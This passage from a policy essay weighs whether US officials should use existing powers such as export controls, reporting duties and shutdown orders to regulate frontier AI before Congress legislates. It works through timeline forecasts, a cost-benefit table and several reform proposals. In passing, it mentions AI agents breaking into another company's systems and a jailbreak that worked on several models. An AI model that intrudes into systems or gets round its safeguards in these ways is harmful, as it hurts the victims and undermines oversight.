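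A surprise that big is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to distrust the new dates. The group's forecasts had already moved during the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measured progress at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little change.

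Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts are far too fast, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. An extrapolation from benchmarks implied that on 1 September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks four times out of five. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so Naam's and METR's findings could both be right. In its own tests, METR also found that models had weak judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

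Unreliable models are less useful for running a research programme, but they can still be dangerous. A criminal can repeat an attack that fails four times out of five until it works. AI agents had already broken into another company's systems by July 2026. Larger dangers still have to be forecast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, although they might have crossed its early-warning threshold. The first premise is therefore strong for serious cyberattacks and less certain for AI that transforms the economy.

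### Whether a law will come first

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Saxena counted eleven that had cleared committee, none of which had reached the House floor. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Winter and Bullock (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, note in their essay *Radical Optionality* that only 27 bills became law in 2023.

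A new law could also be inadequate. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would codify existing federal programmes and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

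The best objection to the second premise is that Congress can move quickly when alarmed, as it did in March 2020. AI companies now accept that some safety rules may belong in law, which removes one obstacle. But people would probably have to see serious harm first, and a new law often takes a year or more to take effect. The premise is therefore likely to hold over the next two years, though probably not over ten.

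### What an old power would achieve, and for how long

Existing law works best for gathering information. Winter and Bullock make this a top priority because an agency that starts collecting reports early will handle them better in a crisis. They say the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. That understates the work, but the burden was still tiny. They add that no AI company covered by the rule objected to the basic idea when Commerce asked for comments.

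Reports reduce risk only if someone can read them and act. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) finds that CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that it needs about $84 million a year to do its job properly. Only Congress can provide that money, so even the safest use of an existing power depends partly on legislators.

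Stopping a model is harder. The June 2026 export letter pushed Anthropic to strengthen a safeguard, but R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls don't suit a hosted model at all. Providers don't ask for users' nationality, software can disguise users' locations, and an American can pass the model's answers to anyone. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, adds that rival models have similar abilities. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he cites British tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. The tests are too small to rank the two models, and Mythos Preview predates the models Commerce restricted. But the results do suggest that switching off one company's product would gain only a little time, which Krikorian accepts is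 worth something.

How long a measure must last depends on the timeline. The next president takes office in January 2029, so an order issued in December 2026 would have just over two years before it could face a change of party. On a two-year timeline, the main threats are a court, which can suspend an order within days, and the administration itself, which withdrew the June letter after 18 days. A ten-year timeline would include at least two inaugurations, and only half of the comparable technology measures survived a change of party.

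### What reliance on old powers costs

Officials working fast are more likely to issue a mistaken order. Switching off Anthropic's models also took them away from people using them for defence. Krikorian reports that Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in a single Firefox release after an early Mythos model found them.

There may also be commercial damage. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign customers learned from the shutdown not to depend on American AI. They point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a downloadable model the next day. Training a frontier model takes far longer than a day, so the letter can have affected only the timing and marketing of that release. They also report that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority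 in 2026. Much of that growth must have other causes, such as price. The loss of trust is plausible, but they have not measured it.

Favouritism is a more serious worry because the government can give an order to one company without applying the same rule to its rivals. R Street notes that the jailbreak behind the June letter also worked on GPT-5.5, but Commerce took no action against that model. Rozenshtein adds that Defense Secretary Hegseth, who was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the letter. None of this proves that officials meant to punish the company, but without a published standard, even an honest official would struggle to demonstrate equal treatment.

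Companies may also become less candid if they think officials will use their disclosures against them. In June, Amazon's report of a flaw led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day, and the next company to find one may hesitate to tell the government. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened. Anthropic did tell the public less than it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying not to help competitors, so the episode is weak evidence that developers fear the government.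 It is better evidence for a confidential reporting duty, which would give officials the information without revealing it to competitors.

Stretching a statute can weaken the law. If the government loses in court, it may have a narrower power when a worse emergency comes. If nobody challenges the order, it becomes a precedent, and R Street warns that any later administration could use the same power against a company it finds inconvenient. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of concentrated power. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of abuse, but concede that one might want officials to be able to take the same steps in a genuine emergency.

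### Acting now compared with waiting for a law

A rough calculation shows how the timeline interacts with the other premises. All the numbers are illustrative:

- Without any government measure, AI causes 100 units of expected harm, spread evenly over the two or ten years before transformative AI arrives. Nothing after that counts.
- An order under an old statute starts at once, lasts up to two years and removes 10% of the harm while it is in force. It has a one-off cost of 3 units.
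- A new law takes effect after three years, replaces any order still in force and removes 40% of the harm from then on, after allowing for its own costs.
- Issuing the order delays the law by six months, because it takes some pressure off Congress.

On the two-year timeline, harm accrues at 50 units a year. The order removes 10 units of harm and has downsides equal to 3, for a net benefit of 7. Waiting for the law achieves nothing because it comes too late.

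On the ten-year timeline, harm accrues at only 10 units a year. Waiting gives the law seven years to work, which removes 28 units of harm. Acting now removes 2 units through the order and 26 through the delayed law, but its drawbacks offset 3 units. The net benefit is 25 units, 3 fewer than from waiting.

| Case | Net benefit of acting now | Net benefit of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
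| Two years, starting numbers | 7 | 0 | Act |
| Two years, order costs 12 units | −2 | 0 | Wait |
| Two years, law could take effect after one year | 14.5 | 20 | Wait |
| Same, but the order does not delay the law | 22 | 20 | Act |
| Ten years, starting numbers | 25 | 28 | Wait |
| Ten years, order costs 0.5 units and does not delay the law | 29.5 | 28 | Act |

The timeline matters mainly because it determines whether the law takes effect in time. With the starting numbers, waiting is better even on a two-year timeline if the law could take effect within about 20 months. How long the order is assumed to delay the law matters just as much. On the ten-year timeline, a six-month delay cancels the entire benefit of the order, even if the order has no other drawbacks. Reasonable people are most likely to disagree about this input, because the evidence that executive action slows Congress down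 is thin.

The calculation doesn't require certainty about timelines. If only the two timelines are possible, acting is better whenever the two-year timeline is more than 30% likely. That threshold depends entirely on invented numbers, but it shows why someone who doubts the AI Futures Project's dates might still favour an order with few downsides.

The calculation also leaves out the option of acting later. Officials could keep a shutdown power in reserve and use it only if a dangerous model appeared. But much of the value of a reporting duty comes from starting it early.

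### What people propose instead

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" requires only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparation, such as hiring experts, testing models and securing them against theft. If transformative AI never comes, the government will have wasted some money. Bullock (2026) still made this case in July, after the shutdown. The approach supports a reporting duty as policy, though the essay sets aside whether the Defense Production Act is the right legal basis. The approach is weaker on a very short timeline because, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge, preparation takes years.

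Lifland and colleagues are more worried about time and want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Very short timelines make the strongest case for a pause, but it is the measure existing American law is least suited to support, because a court would probably strike down a national halt to training.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a statute with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for something similar days before the June letter. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A statute would deal with many of the objections to the fifth premise, but only once Congress had passed it.

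One way to get agreement sooner is to pass a law now that takes effect only when a specified condition is met. LawAI gives the example of a rule on exporting risky models that would take effect once an automated system could identify them with error rates of at most 1%, at a cost of at most $10,000 per check. People who expect slow progress could accept such a law because it might not apply for years. But an official who disliked the rule could delay it by refusing to find that the condition had been met.

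Rasser also wants a statute, with a new review agency and remedies that match the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a fix and monitoring. A model that gives moderate help to criminals might get a restricted release, and one with a high-risk ability and weak safeguards would face temporary limits. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The agency would check the claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary remedy and publish written findings within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Rasser defends the short 72-hour deadline on the grounds that the agency would only be testing a specific claim about a model it had already examined before release.

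R Street is the most sceptical of intervention. It sees software vulnerabilities as normal problems that companies patch, and thinks arbitrary orders make American AI less attractive abroad. This is a good criticism of the June letter but less convincing as a general policy, because R Street doesn't say what to do about a model whose dangerous abilities can't be fixed with a patch.

### Conditions that would make reliance more defensible

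Officials could adopt some of these protections without waiting for Congress. The table shows how they would apply to the reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 and to a shutdown order like the June letter.

| Condition | Reporting duty | Shutdown order |
|---|---|---|
| A stated standard that applies to every developer | Met: a published compute threshold | Not met: no public test of what makes a model too dangerous |
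| An expiry date | Not met, but easy to add | Not met: in force "until further notice" |
| Published reasons | Mostly met: Commerce explained its questions, apart from the catch-all category | Not met: no supporting facts |
| Early independent review | Possible: a company can challenge the rule in court | Difficult: Congress has exempted most export decisions from normal review |
| Limits on how officials use disclosures | Partly met: the Act protects confidential information, but officials could still act on it | Not met: a disclosure led to the order |

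A reporting duty would need only modest changes. Commerce could drop the open-ended questions and end the duty after two years unless it published a new justification. It should also be able to update the threshold, because Winter and Bullock expect any fixed compute threshold to become a poor guide as smaller models improve. Commerce could promise not to penalise a company merely for reporting a problem, but should not promise to ignore a dangerous one. With those changes, the duty would be worth having on either timeline, as long as someone in government had the time and skill to read the reports.

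A shutdown order should meet a much higher standard, because it harms customers immediately. Officials would need evidence that the model has a severely dangerous ability that other available models lack, and a reason to think restricting access would keep that ability from attackers. They should first ask for a fix or a narrower release, unless an attack is already under way. CAISI could check the evidence within 72 hours, and the order could expire after 30 days unless Commerce published its findings. An order that met these conditions might be justified even on a ten-year timeline, since the danger would already be present.

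Commerce could write all of that into its own procedures, but it cannot give courts a power of review that Congress has withheld.
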